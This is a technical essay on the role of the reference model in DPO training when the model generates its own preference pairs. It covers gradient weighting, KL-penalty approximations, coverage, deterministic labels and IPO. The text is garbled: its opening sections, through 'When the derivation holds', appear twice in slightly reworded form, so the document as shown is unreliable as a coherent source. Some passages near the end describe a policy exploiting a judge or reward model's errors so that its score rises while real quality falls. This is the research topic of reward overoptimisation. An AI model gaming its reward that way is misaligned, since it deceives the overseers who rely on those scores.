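# Does the reference model in DPO matter when the model writes its own preference pairs?

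## How DPO uses a reference model, and what self-generated pairs are

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that a judge preferred, and an answer y⁻ that the judge rejected. The policy, πθ, is the language model being trained. The reference model, πref, is frozen and is usually a copy of the policy from before training. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate reward model to predict human preferences and then optimise the language model against its predictions.

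In TRL, an open-source training library, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* uses the initial policy as the reference by default. The user must either keep this second model in memory or run it over the whole dataset beforehand and store the results. The reference is usually included to keep the trained model near its starting point. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) says DPO "implicitly enforces a KL constraint" to the frozen model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint in nearly the same way. It is less clear how much the reference adds when the model being trained wrote both answers in every pair. Such answers are already likely under the starting model, so a practitioner may reasonably wonder whether the reference makes any difference.

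### Log-probabilities, KL divergence and Bradley-Terry

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

log πθ(y|x) = Σₜ log πθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities. If each token has probability 0.8, a 200-token answer has a total log-probability of about −45, and a 400-token answer about −89.

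The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the direction that matters for RLHF it is

KL(πθ‖πref) = the average of log πθ(y|x) − log πref(y|x), over answers y sampled from πθ

KL(πθ‖πref) is zero when the two models agree completely, and infinite if the policy ever produces an answer to which the reference gives probability zero. Estimating it requires samples from the policy as it changes, whereas samples from the frozen reference are enough to estimate the opposite direction, KL(πref‖πθ). This difference is central to the analysis in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024).

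DPO also needs a model of how judges choose. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal rewards, the judge is equally likely to prefer either one. If their rewards differ by 1, the judge has a 73% chance of preferring the one with the higher reward, and if they differ by 2, the chance is 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the preferences, because they depend only on the difference between rewards.

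### From the penalised reward to the loss

The starting point is the objective of RLHF, which is to find the policy that maximises

(average of r(x,y) over answers from πθ) − β · KL(πθ‖πref)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

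This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation, over policies, of the average of log(πθ/πref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution,

π\*(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of πref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π\*, the quantity to minimise is KL(πθ‖π\*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\* itself.

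A small example shows the effect of β. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The optimal policy raises the probability of the third answer from 0.1 to 0.12 with β = 5, to 0.45 with β = 0.5, and to more than 0.999 with β = 0.1. An answer with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability at any β.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it runs over every possible text. The trick in DPO is to turn the solution round and write the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

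r(x,y) = β · log(π\*(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, Z(x) cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of π\* and fitting the judge's choices by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β · [ log(πθ(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)) − log(πθ(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)) ] )

The terms can also be grouped by model, which gives the loss −log σ(β(Δθ − Δref)). Here Δθ is the policy's margin, the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and Δref is the same margin under the reference. The code published by Rafailov and colleagues computes the loss this way. With a frozen reference, Δref is a fixed number for each pair, so a user can calculate it in advance, and reference-free losses such as SimPO can leave it out and still have something to train on.

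TRL sets β to 0.1 by default, and a higher value means less deviation from the reference, according to its documentation. Some papers write the coefficient as 1/β, which reverses the meaning. If the judge prefers y⁺ in a pair 88% of the time, the reward gap is 2. At β = 1, the fitted policy's margin exceeds the reference's by 2, so the ratio between the two answers' probabilities grows about sevenfold. At β = 0.1, the margin exceeds the reference's by 20, and the ratio grows nearly 500 million times. Even that is a modest change per token in an answer of several hundred tokens.

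### When the derivation holds

In the ideal case, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is π\*, the policy that perfect reinforcement learning with the KL penalty would reach. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that preference-training methods reach the same policy only with full data coverage and infinite computation. Real training falls short of the ideal in several ways, some of which matter more than others for self-generated pairs.

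DPO assumes that the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the reward gaps add up and A must beat C 88% of the time. A judge who prefers A to C only 73% of the time still ranks the answers consistently, but no set of rewards reproduces all three percentages. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure this mismatch by summing the log-odds of preference around triples of answers, and prove that a larger model does not remove it. Using self-generated pairs doesn't help either, because the mismatch comes from the judge's choices.

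There also have to be enough labels. A typical dataset has one label per pair, and the probability that best fits a single label is 100%. This corresponds to an infinite reward gap, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as Δθ grows, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that dropping the separate reward model removes a source of regularisation, and that DPO policies may then converge to deterministic answers. This diagnosis motivated IPO, a variant of DPO whose squared loss has a finite target for the gap. This weakness in DPO seems to me the most damaging to the simple view that β keeps the policy close to the reference model, because it requires only an ordinary dataset and long enough training.

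## How DPO uses a reference model, and what self-generated pairs are

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt x, an answer y⁺ that a judge preferred, and an answer y⁻ that the judge rejected. The policy, πθ, is the language model being trained. The reference model, πref, is frozen, and is usually a copy of the policy from before training. DPO scores an answer by how much more probable the policy makes it than the reference does. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate reward model to predict human preferences and then optimise the language model against its predictions.

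In TRL, an open-source training library, Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* uses the initial policy as the reference by default. The user must either keep this second model in memory or run it over the whole dataset beforehand and store the results. The usual reason for using a reference is that it keeps the trained model near its starting point. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), DPO "implicitly enforces a KL constraint" to the frozen model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the constraint in nearly the same way. When the model being trained wrote both answers in every pair, the starting model already assigns them fairly high probability, so it is less clear whether the reference adds enough to justify the extra memory or computation.

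### Log-probabilities, KL divergence and Bradley-Terry

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and gives each token a probability that depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these numbers, so its logarithm is a sum:

log πθ(y|x) = Σₜ log πθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each token's log-probability is zero or negative, so longer answers tend to have lower total log-probabilities. If each token has probability 0.8, a 200-token answer has a log-probability of about −45, and a 400-token answer about −89.

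The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the direction that RLHF uses, it is

KL(πθ‖πref) = the average of log πθ(y|x) − log πref(y|x), over answers y sampled from πθ

KL(πθ‖πref) is zero when the two models agree completely, and infinite if the policy gives any probability to an answer that has none under the reference. Estimating it requires samples from the policy as it changes, while samples from the frozen reference are enough to estimate the opposite direction, KL(πref‖πθ). This difference is central to the analysis in *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024).

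DPO also needs a model of how judges choose. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the probability of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two answers have equal rewards, each wins half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change any of the preferences.

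### From the penalised reward to the loss

The starting point is the objective of RLHF, which is to find the policy that maximises

(average of r(x,y) over answers from πθ) − β · KL(πθ‖πref)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. According to Rafailov and colleagues, this penalty keeps the policy to outputs on which the reward model is still accurate and stops it from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers.

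This problem has an exact solution. Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a minimisation of the average of log(πθ/πref) − r/β. Now define a new distribution,

π∗(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of πref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. In terms of π∗, the quantity to minimise is KL(πθ‖π∗) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π∗ itself.

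A small example shows the effect of β. Suppose the reference model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The optimal policy raises the third answer's probability from 0.10 to 0.12 when β = 5, to 0.45 when β = 0.5, and to more than 0.999 when β = 0.1. An answer with probability zero under the reference model keeps probability zero at any β.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, because it runs over every possible text. DPO avoids the problem by turning the solution round and writing the reward in terms of the policy that is optimal for it:

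r(x,y) = β · log(π∗(y|x)/πref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

Since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same for both answers, Z(x) cancels. Putting the trainable policy in place of π∗ and fitting the judge's choices by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β · [ log(πθ(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)) − log(πθ(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)) ] )

The terms can also be grouped by model. If Δθ is the policy's margin, the log-probability of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and Δref is the same margin under the reference, then the loss is −log σ(β(Δθ − Δref)). The code published by Rafailov and colleagues computes it this way. With a frozen reference, Δref is a fixed number for each pair, so a user can calculate it in advance, and reference-free losses such as SimPO can omit it and still have a training signal.

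TRL sets β to 0.1 by default, and a higher value should mean less deviation from the reference. (Some authors put 1/β in front of the penalty, which reverses the meaning.) If the judge prefers y⁺ in a pair 88% of the time, the reward gap is 2. At β = 1, the fitted policy's log-probability margin between the two answers exceeds the reference's by 2, so the ratio of their probabilities is about seven times what it was under the reference. At β = 0.1, the margin exceeds the reference's by 20 and the ratio is nearly 500 million times as large, although this is a modest change per token over several hundred tokens.

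### When the derivation holds

In the ideal case, minimising the DPO loss gives π∗, the same policy that perfect reinforcement learning with the KL penalty would reach. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that preference-training methods agree in this way only with full data coverage and infinite computation. Real training does not fully meet these conditions, and sampling the pairs from the model itself makes up for only some of the shortfalls.

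The judge's choices have to follow the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the reward gaps add up, so A must beat C 88% of the time. A judge who prefers A to C only 73% of the time ranks the answers consistently, but no set of rewards reproduces these preference rates. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this mismatch by summing the log-odds of preference around triples of answers, and proves that a larger model does not remove it.

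For β to limit how far the policy moves, there also have to be enough labels per pair. A typical dataset has only one. The probability that best fits a single verdict is 100%, which corresponds to an infinite reward gap, so the loss on that pair keeps falling as Δθ grows, whatever the value of β. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) relays the explanation behind IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss and a finite target for the gap. On that explanation, dropping the separate reward model removes a source of regularisation, and DPO policies may then converge to deterministic answers. This is probably the strongest objection to treating β as a limit on movement, since it requires only an ordinary dataset and long enough training.

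The condition that bears most directly on self-generated pairs is coverage, which means that the reference gives reasonable probability to every answer a policy might produce. Song and colleagues prove that DPO has no performance guarantee without coverage, and they assume that both answers in each pair come from the reference. For example, suppose the reference gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, while the policy gives each of them 0.495 and gives 0.01 to a third answer that appears in no pair. The ratio between the first two answers is the same under both models, so the DPO loss is the same as if the policy matched the reference. But KL(πθ‖πref) is infinite, because the reference gives the third answer zero probability. In practice, a language model gives every text at least a tiny probability, so the divergence would be large but finite. The proof also shows only that such policies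 fit the data, and Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that it is unclear whether DPO training would ever produce one.

Gopalan and colleagues add the condition that the policy must be able to represent any distribution over answers, which no network of practical size can do. In their example, a policy with one adjustable parameter chooses among three answers, and the parameter can raise the probability of the second-best answer only by lowering that of the best. If most pairs compare the second-best answer with the worst, DPO makes the best answer less likely and leaves the average reward below its starting value, even with unlimited clean labels. Sampling pairs directly from the starting policy prevents this in the example, because that policy is uniform and all three comparisons would appear equally often. DPO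 would then make the best answer more likely, but filtering the samples before pairing them can bring the imbalance back.

### Who writes the answers, and who judges them

A pair is self-generated when both answers came from the model being trained or from its starting version. Only some of the original DPO experiments used such pairs. For a film-review task, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts from their own fine-tuned GPT-2-large, formed all six pairs per prompt, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the winners. Their summarisation pairs came from a different but similarly trained model, and their dialogue pairs came from an unknown model. Humans judged both of these sets. The researchers tracked KL(πθ‖πref) only in the film-review task.

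Self-generated data come in three regimes, which differ in how often someone samples again:

- **One batch from the starting model.** The developer samples once, collects verdicts and trains. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, is a recent case: its developers ranked several attempts per task from the starting model, paired the two best with the two worst, and kept about 21,000 pairs. The answers match the policy on the first step and become stale as it moves.
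- **Repeated rounds.** After training on one batch, the developer samples a new one from the updated policy. In the version that Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse, the reference stays at the original model while the writer of the answers changes every round.
- **Fresh samples at every step.** Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, drew two answers from the current policy at each training iteration and had another language model choose between them.

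Strictly, "on-policy" describes only answers sampled from the current policy. The sampler and the reference are separate choices, so *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives them separate symbols. They are the same model at the start of a one-batch run, which makes it easy to attribute an effect of one to the other.

The judge is chosen separately and may be a person, a reward model, another language model, or the policy itself, as in self-rewarding models. Fresh answers do not make the judge more accurate. Tajwar and colleagues stress that on-policy training usually still scores answers with a reward model learned from older data, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeated training on one AI annotator's signals can lead to overfitting or degeneracy.

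### Four hazards and three positions

Four things can go wrong in preference training, and a reference model might in principle guard against each. One is drift from the starting model, usually measured by KL(πθ‖πref). Training is meant to cause some drift, and Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that penalizing all drift can also limit improvement.

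DPO can also cause likelihood displacement, in which preferred answers lose probability even though the loss improves. For example, if the probability of y⁺ falls from 0.10 to 0.04 and that of y⁻ falls from 0.05 to 0.01, the ratio between them doubles. The loss improves, but the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair.

Growing length is a risk because judges often favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple prompt, preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

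The last is overoptimisation, in which the model exploits the judge's errors, so the judge's score keeps rising while real quality falls. RLHF has a KL penalty largely for this reason. It is doubtful that DPO gets the same benefit. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a proof that replacing the KL divergence with the χ² divergence makes training robust to overoptimisation in a way that standard DPO is not.

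There are three views on what the reference model contributes when the pairs are self-generated. The first is that it keeps the policy near its starting point, because the loss rewards only changes relative to πref and β limits how large those changes need to be. The second is that answers sampled from the model keep training close to what it already does, with or without a reference. The third is that Δref only sets a different margin for each pair, which affects how hard training pushes on that pair but does not hold the policy near its starting point.

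## What the reference term does to a pair the model wrote itself

DPO trains by gradient descent, in which each step moves the model's parameters a little way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β · σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)) · ∇Δθ

The factor ∇Δθ is the direction that raises the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. It doesn't depend on the reference model, because Δref is a fixed number for each pair and disappears on differentiation. The reference model affects the gradient only through σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)), a weight between 0 and 1. On a single pair, it can therefore change the size of a step but not its direction. Over a batch, it can also change the direction, because the weights determine how much each pair counts.

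*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) calls the reference model a "data weight adjuster" for this reason. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without this weight can cause the language model to degenerate.

### Starting weights with and without the reference

When training starts from the reference model, Δθ initially equals Δref, so every pair starts with a weight of σ(0) = 1/2. Deleting Δref from the loss changes the weight to σ(−βΔθ), which initially equals σ(−βΔref). Pairs then start with different weights, depending on which answer the model already found more likely.

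Suppose the model writes two 300-token answers with log-probabilities of −210 and −240, and β is 0.1. With the reference, the pair starts at 0.5 whichever answer the judge prefers. Without it, the pair starts at σ(−3) = 0.047 if the judge prefers the likelier answer, and at σ(3) = 0.953 if the judge prefers the other. Training pushes 20 times as hard in the second case, although the two answers differ by only 0.1 per token on average. The weights then fall as training raises the margin:

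| Rise in Δθ since the start | With the reference | Without it, likelier answer preferred | Without it, less likely answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.018 | 0.881 |
| 30 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.500 |
| 60 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | 0.047 |

With the reference, the weight depends on how far the margin has moved rather than on its current value. If the judge prefers the less likely answer, the margin may have to rise by 30 just to make the two answers equally probable, and by then the weight with the reference has fallen to 0.047. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, use "premature satisfaction" to describe the weight fading while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Reference-free losses such as SimPO also divide by length, so their starting weights differ from those in the table.

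### How the judge's taste shifts Δref

When both answers are independent samples from the reference model, the reference term does not systematically favour either one before labelling. Swapping y₁ and y₂ flips the sign of log πref(y₁|x) − log πref(y₂|x) but leaves its distribution unchanged, so the difference is symmetric around zero. This remains true if the developer samples at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens, as long as both answers use the same temperature. The symmetry can fail if two different models wrote the answers, because the reference model may consistently assign higher probability to one model's style.

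The judge's verdict determines the sign of Δref for each pair, but not its size. If the verdicts were unrelated to probability, Δref would stay symmetric around zero. The average starting weight without the reference would then still be 1/2, because σ(z) and σ(−z) add up to one. Individual weights would vary widely, so dropping the reference would shift weight from some pairs to others without changing the average.

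Real judges have preferences that correlate with probability, most obviously about length. If two answers have 200 and 400 tokens, each token has a probability of 0.8, and the judge prefers the longer answer, Δref is about −45. Without the reference, that pair starts with a weight of 0.99 at β = 0.1. A judge who prefers conventional phrasing would shift Δref upward.

The available measurements come from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset whose answers other models wrote. Liu and colleagues found that two 7-billion-parameter models, before DPO training, gave the higher probability to the answer GPT-4 preferred in only about 44% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues calculated Δref under several references based on Llama 3 8B. Even under a reference already trained with SimPO, it was negative for about 45% of the pairs. These figures reflect both the judge's preferences and differences in style between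 the writers. When one model writes both answers, those differences are gone, so any shift in Δref comes from the judge.

The usual way of building self-generated pairs probably makes the shift larger. Pan and colleagues sampled six answers per prompt from each of two instruction-tuned models, once, before training. They scored the answers with a reward model and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. If a reward model's scores rise even slightly with length, the best and worst of six answers will differ more in length, on average, than two picked at random.

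### When the loss acts like a KL penalty

The weight describes the reference's effect on one pair at one moment. Its relation to the KL penalty of RLHF becomes clearer on averaging over many pairs. Let z = β(Δθ − Δref). While z is small, the DPO loss is approximately

−log σ(z) ≈ log 2 − z/2 + z²/8

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) expands a family of preference losses in this way. The term −z/2 pushes the margin up on every pair, and its gradient does not depend on the reference. The term z²/8 pulls the policy's margin back towards the reference's. The approximation is good at z = 1 (0.318, against a true loss of 0.313) but poor at z = 3 (0.318, against 0.049).

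To see what the squared term penalises, write w(y) for the log-ratio log(πθ(y|x)/πref(y|x)). Then Δθ − Δref equals w(y⁺) − w(y⁻). Squaring removes the sign, so it no longer matters which answer the judge preferred. If both answers are independent samples from a distribution μ, and E is the average over μ, then

½ · E[(w(y₁) − w(y₂))²] = E[w²] − (E[w])² = Var(w)

The average of z²/8 is therefore β²/4 times the variance of the log-ratio over the distribution the answers were drawn from. This variance is zero when the policy's probability for each of those answers is the same multiple of the reference model's.

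The answers in a dataset stay the same when the policy changes, so the gradient treats μ as fixed:

∇Var(w) = 2 · ( E[w · ∇log πθ] − E[w] · E[∇log πθ] )

When μ is the current policy, the average of ∇log πθ over its own samples is zero, because its probabilities always add up to one. This leaves 2 · E[w · ∇log πθ], which is twice the gradient of KL(πθ‖πref). *VarGrad* (Richter, Boustati and colleagues, 2020) proved the equivalent result for half the variance, in work on approximating one probability distribution with another. Tang and colleagues applied it to preference losses, but their equation omits the factor of 2 because of a stray ½ in the derivative of the square.

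The same squared quantity appears in reinforcement learning, where developers often add an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss. Tang and Munos (2025) compared several estimates in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, using answers sampled from the current policy. Differentiating half the squared log-ratio gives the correct KL gradient, while differentiating the plain log-ratio gives a gradient of zero on average, which adds noise but no penalty. They also warn that penalties computed token by token leave out the effect of each token on later ones. DPO avoids this problem because its squared term uses the log-ratio of the whole answer.

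Self-generated pairs satisfy the condition at the start of training, when the policy and the sampler are the same model. At the first step, w is zero for every answer, so the reference term exerts no pull. Over the next few steps, its pull closely follows the KL gradient. The match then weakens for several reasons.

As the pairs become stale, the pull toward the reference can become too strong or too weak. Suppose the reference gives each of two possible answers to a prompt a probability of 0.5, and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. The gradient of the variance is then 2.8 times as large over samples from the reference as over fresh samples. But if the policy comes to favour an answer that the old samples don't contain, the squared term doesn't pull on that answer directly. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives a related result, that the gradient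 of the squared log-ratio over samples from the reference matches that of the opposite divergence, KL(πref‖πθ), to first order while the two models are nearly equal. Once they differ more, it generally matches neither direction of the KL divergence.

The identity also fails when the pairs are chosen by score, because the best and worst of six answers are not two independent samples from the policy. Once training has made high-scoring answers more likely, the log-ratios of the best and worst will tend to be further apart than those of a random pair, so the squared term will overstate the variance. Labelling two random samples doesn't cause this problem, because the label only changes the sign of the difference, and squaring removes the sign. A low sampling temperature has a separate effect, because μ is then a sharpened version of the model from the start.

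Finally, the logistic curve flattens as z grows. The weight σ(−z) equals a constant push of 1/2 minus a pull of 1/2 − σ(−z), which comes from the reference. In the quadratic approximation, the pull is z/4, so it exceeds the push once z passes 2, and the margin settles there. In the actual loss, the pull is 0.23 at z = 1, 0.38 at z = 2 and 0.48 at z = 4, and it never reaches 0.5, so on a given pair the reference can slow the growth of the margin but can't reverse it. This seems to me the main reason to doubt that DPO contains an ordinary KL penalty, which would eventually outweigh the gain from moving further.

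Tang and colleagues tested the link between KL(πθ‖πref) and half the mean squared difference in log-ratios by recording both while they trained a 700-million-parameter model with a squared loss. Their data were a fixed set of summaries that other models had written and people had judged. With a large β the two quantities rose together, but with a small β the link broke down as the policy moved away from the reference. In the range where they rose together, the KL divergence went from about 0.3 to 32 and the squared term from about 0.03 to 3. Tang and colleagues read this as greater variation in the KL divergence, but both grew about a hundredfold. The result supports the claim that the link holds mainly near the starting point, but the experiment did not directly measure how much closer the link would be for self-generated pairs.

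### Policies with the same loss but different KL

The squared term applies only to answers that appear in some pair. Suppose the reference gives answers a, b and c probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the only pair prefers a to b. Two quite different policies fit that pair equally well:

| Model | Probabilities of a, b, c | Ratio of a to b | Loss at β = 0.1 | KL to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
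| Reference | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Policy 1 | 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 5 | 0.626 | 0.16 |
| Policy 2 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.94 | 5 | 0.626 | 1.95 |

Both policies quadruple the ratio of a to b, so they have the same loss at any β. Policy 1 moves probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. Policy 2 cuts the preferred answer's probability by nine tenths and puts nearly all the probability on c, which no judge has looked at. Raising β makes further growth in the ratio less worthwhile, but it doesn't favour either policy.

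The problem also doesn't depend on the shape of DPO's loss. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that their method, IPO, has infinitely many best-fitting policies when one of three answers never appears in the data. Song and colleagues extend their own coverage result to IPO. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the general point that DPO and IPO control the ratio between two answers but not the policy's distance from the reference.

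Sampling the pairs from the reference helps if there are enough of them. With many independent pairs for this prompt, c would appear regularly, and the variance of the log-ratio over the reference's samples would be 0.43 for policy 1 and 2.82 for policy 2. The squared term would then clearly favour policy 1. Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best policy when the sampler can produce every answer the reference can and the policy is limited to those same answers. But their proof concerns the average over all possible pairs. In the example, a single pair has an 81% chance of not containing c. For a real prompt, even a large dataset leaves out almost every possible answer.

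Training also favors some policies over others with equal loss. Suppose the policy were a table with a separate adjustable score for each answer. Gradient descent on this pair would raise a's score, lower b's by the same amount and leave c's unchanged. When the ratio reached 5, the probabilities would be about 0.77, 0.15 and 0.08, and the KL divergence would be 0.16, as for policy 1. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a step on a and b can also raise or lower c's score. Sharing parameters may help, because pairs from thousands of other prompts also constrain how the model treats c, but it can also do harm, for instance through likelihood displacement.

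### Labels that never vary

For answers that do appear in the pairs, β sets a definite limit on how far the policy's margin moves from the reference's only if verdicts on the same pair sometimes differ. Suppose the dataset contains many verdicts on one pair, and 80% of them favor the same answer. Those verdicts push the margin up, and the rest push it down. The two effects balance where β(Δθ − Δref) = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which at β = 0.1 puts the policy's margin 13.9 above the reference's.

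If every verdict agrees, the margin has no upper limit at any β, just as with a single label. Azar and colleagues show that the best-fitting policy then gives the losing answer a probability of zero. Small samples are often unanimous even when opinion is divided. Three verdicts on the pair above have a 51% chance of all favouring the more popular answer.

A reward model labels a pair the same way every time, because it always gives the same answer the same score. In the self-generated data of Pan and colleagues, the top answer to each prompt always wins and the bottom one always loses. In the pairs built for *OffSeeker*, neither of the two best attempts at a task ever loses and neither of the two worst ever wins, so the margins of all four pairs can grow without limit at once. An ordinary DPO label discards how close the two scores were. If the reward model was trained on the Bradley-Terry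 assumption, a developer could turn the score gap into a probability and use it as a soft label, which would restore a finite target for the margin.

Azar and colleagues showed this effect in a toy problem with three possible answers and no language model. The data contained one preference for each of the three pairs of answers, and the preferences formed a consistent ranking. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run ten times. DPO put essentially all the probability on the top-ranked answer at every regularisation strength they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference when regularisation was strong.

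IPO's finite target applies even to unanimous labels. If τ is IPO's coefficient for the KL penalty, the loss for one pair is

( Δθ − Δref − 1/(2τ) )²

IPO's loss rises again if the margin overshoots its target, so the reference can pull the policy back. Its objective replaces the reward with the answer's win rate, which is its average chance of beating a sample from μ. The optimal policy is then proportional to πref(y|x) · exp(win rate/τ). A win rate can't exceed 1, so the ratio between two answers' probabilities can grow from its value under the reference by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), which is 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. DPO has no such limit. Its reward increases as much when the chance of winning goes from 0.99 to 0.999 as when it goes from 0.5 to 0.91. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also explains that DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can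 therefore dominate the KL term.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* emphasises that IPO's solution also separates the effects of the sampler and the reference. The sampler affects only the win rates, which modify the reference's probabilities.

The DPO and IPO losses are nearly the same at the start of training. The quadratic approximation to DPO is minimized at Δθ − Δref = 2/β, which is also IPO's target when τ = β/4. DPO with β = 0.1 therefore begins like IPO with τ = 0.025 and departs from it as the logistic curve flattens. Because IPO's target is fixed, a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly if the reference's margin is negative enough, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so a pair that starts at Δref = −30 ends at −25.

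Tang and colleagues are less worried about DPO. They argue that real preferences are almost never deterministic, and that losses like DPO's then behave reasonably well. This is a fair point about human judges, especially since conflicting labels on similar answers to other prompts can also limit the margin. It is less reassuring when a fixed reward model supplies every label, because the network may learn to predict the labels so well that few of them conflict.

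Even then, β affects how fast the margin grows. Under plain gradient descent, if the size of ∇Δθ stays roughly constant, each doubling of the step count eventually adds about 0.69/β to the margin, or about 7 at β = 0.1 and 0.7 at β = 1. Adam, the optimiser that Azar and colleagues used, enlarges small gradients, so growth would probably slow less. Practical runs are also much shorter than theirs relative to the amount of data. Pan and colleagues, for example, went through their pairs only once. When labels never vary, how far a policy moves therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β.

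## The case that the reference term protects the model

A judge is most reliable on answers like those it has already seen. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens on other answers, using a fixed reward model in place of human judges. They trained a proxy reward model on the fixed model's labels and then optimised language models against the proxy. Beyond a certain point, further optimisation lowered the scores the fixed model gave.

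In DPO, the log-ratio β · log(πθ/πref) takes the place of a separate reward model, and the policy can exploit it. The log-ratio is learned from a finite set of preference judgments, so it is accurate only on answers like those in the pairs. When the model writes its own pairs, those answers come from the policy at the start of training. As training changes the policy, it begins to write answers unlike any that were judged, and a fixed batch of pairs can't correct the log-ratio's errors on them.

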